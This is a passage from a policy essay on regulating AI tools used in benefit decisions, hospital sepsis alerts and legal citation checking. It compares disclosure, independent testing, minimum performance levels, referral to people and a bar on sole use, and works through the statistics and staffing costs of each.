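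Mandatory independent testing produces evidence before anyone is harmed. The main burden is staff time. Checking about 800 files, the number suggested earlier for the confidence band that staff accept without reading, would take 1,600 hours, and an update might require repeating much of that work. Small providers would find this hard, though 20 offices sharing one test would each contribute only 80 hours.

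A testing requirement is most likely to fail if the tester depends on the provider for work. Faigman co-founded a company that sold lawyers and judges independent peer reviews of expert reports. Many lawyers preferred reviews that supported their side, some judges were reluctant to hire a for-profit business, and the company closed in 2020. AI providers would likewise prefer favorable reviews. The regulator should therefore assign the tester, collect the fee itself and publish every result, including failures.

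A minimum performance level is the only one of the five that can keep a well-documented but bad product off the market. It also spares providers from guessing what will satisfy an official. But a fair test of a strict limit needs a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of accepted lines are wrong, a provider that tests 500 lines can find at most 16 errors. A product with a true error rate of 4% would fail that test nearly 80% of the time. With 5,000 lines it would pass about 96% of the time, but if every line came from a different file, the test would take 10,000 hours.

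Providers can also meet a limit without making the product safer. As earlier examples showed, a product can have a low average error rate but a high one for claimants with handwritten files. Providers can also meet a limit on false statements by having the software write less. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, in which 42% contained hallucinations and 47% left out something clinically relevant. The study rated the average potential harm as low, and the model is now old, but a rule that counted only hallucinations would have missed the omissions, which were more common. Regulators should therefore set limits for each important group, with a separate limit for omissions.

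Under a duty to abstain or refer, software handles the cases where it is reliable and sends the rest to a person. This is the best use of a confidence score, provided that the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The duty does not catch errors that the software makes with high confidence. It also requires enough staff to handle the referrals. If the software refers 100 files a week at two hours each, and staff have only 80 hours, the backlog grows by 60 files every week, and claimants with difficult files wait longest. The regulator should therefore require the office to show that it has enough staff before it starts using the software.

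A rule against using a score as the sole ground for a decision is easy to explain and needs no statistics, but it is also easy to evade. After *Loomis*, a judge can consider a risk score and then list other reasons for the sentence, and a caseworker could write "the medical evidence as a whole" after reading only the summary. Even a real second reason may come from the same software. The rule would be more effective if the other ground had to be something a person had read in the original file and cited by page number. Regulators could also limit the rule to decisions against the person, since wrongly granting a benefit costs public money but does not leave a disabled person without an income.

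### Whether AI should only have to match people

Providers can fairly object that no one sets such conditions for caseworkers or doctors. If staff reading files by hand get 8% of claims wrong, refusing software that would reduce this to 6% leaves more people with wrong decisions. Delay also harms claimants, and those who wait months for someone to read 300 pages may prefer a quick answer with the same risk of error. By this argument, AI should only have to match the error rate of the people it assists.

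This is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but few offices have measured how often their staff are wrong. Mukundan and colleagues insist that human procedures need equivalent scrutiny, which rules out both a provider's assumption that people are unreliable and an office's assumption that they are sound. The silent trial described earlier could measure both error rates if experienced staff checked the caseworkers' decisions as well as the software's summaries.

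Providers should also compare people working with the software to people working without it. Mukundan and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,298 people considered ten medical scenarios. Those who used a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, although the models did well when tested alone. A provider that shows only that its model outperforms doctors or caseworkers has not shown how well people perform when they use it.

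Total errors can fall while a serious kind of error becomes more common. Suppose that in 1,000 claims, staff working alone wrongly refuse 20 people and wrongly pay 60, while staff with the software wrongly refuse 35 and wrongly pay 25. Total errors fall from 80 to 60, but 15 more people lose benefits they are entitled to. Regulators should therefore require systems to at least match people on each serious kind of error separately. Where people do badly, a regulator may reasonably require more, since a poor human record is a reason to improve the process rather than automate it at the same standard.

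None of this justifies showing an inaccurate score. If the software writes better summaries than a person but gives lines a 92% confidence score when only 80% of them are correct, the office can keep the summaries and remove the percentages.

### Three decisions

The right combination depends on how much harm an error does and how easily someone can catch it.

| | Citation checker | Hospital sepsis alert | Benefit refusal |
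| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Separate error rates for invented cases and unsupported ones | Results by threshold, to hospitals | Results to the regulator and staff, notice to the claimant |
| Independent testing | Voluntary, on a shared test | Before sale, then a silent trial in each hospital | Before use, after updates, and by random audit |
| Minimum performance | None | Set before the trial, for cases found and false alarms | Limits on errors accepted unread, by type of file |
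| Referral to a person | Lawyer looks up anything unverified | Clinician assesses every alert | Caseworker reads the whole file before refusing |
| Bar on sole use | Not needed if the lawyer stays responsible | A low score alone may not rule out sepsis | No refusal based only on a score or summary |

A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, so a citation checker needs the least regulation. The lawyer does need to know its error rate, though. If 1% of the citations that the checker passes are invented and the errors are independent, about a third of briefs with 40 citations will contain at least one invented citation (1 − 0.99^40). A lawyer who saw that figure would keep looking up every case. Disclosing the error rate works less well for people who represent themselves, because they may not know how to look up a case, so a court should have such a tool tested before offering it to them.

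A missed case of sepsis can kill within hours, and a hospital cannot find out during the emergency whether its alert works. That justifies testing before sale and again in each hospital. The most relevant figure is how many patients the alert finds whom clinicians would have missed or treated later. In Michigan, only 7% of all sepsis patients were both missed by clinicians and flagged by Epic's first model, a figure that cannot be worked out from the model's AUROC. Comparing the alert with clinicians is useful here because they remain in charge and the alert is supposed to add to what they notice. A hospital might let an alert trigger a blood test automatically, since a needless test does little harm. A low score is more dangerous because it may reassure staff, and the same model missed two-thirds of cases.

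The benefit refusal needs all five instruments. The claimant may not know about the error, may be too ill to appeal, and can lose her income for months even if she wins. The office should also have to prepare a Validity Case, because the main risk may be inferring "not disabled" from "no treatment", and no score covers that inference. The extra work is manageable if the rule is limited to refusals. An office that decides 10,000 claims a year and refuses 3,000 would spend 6,000 hours reading files before refusing claims, compared with 20,000 if it read every file. The software could still speed up the other 7,000 decisions, and random audits would show whether it was granting claims it shouldn't.
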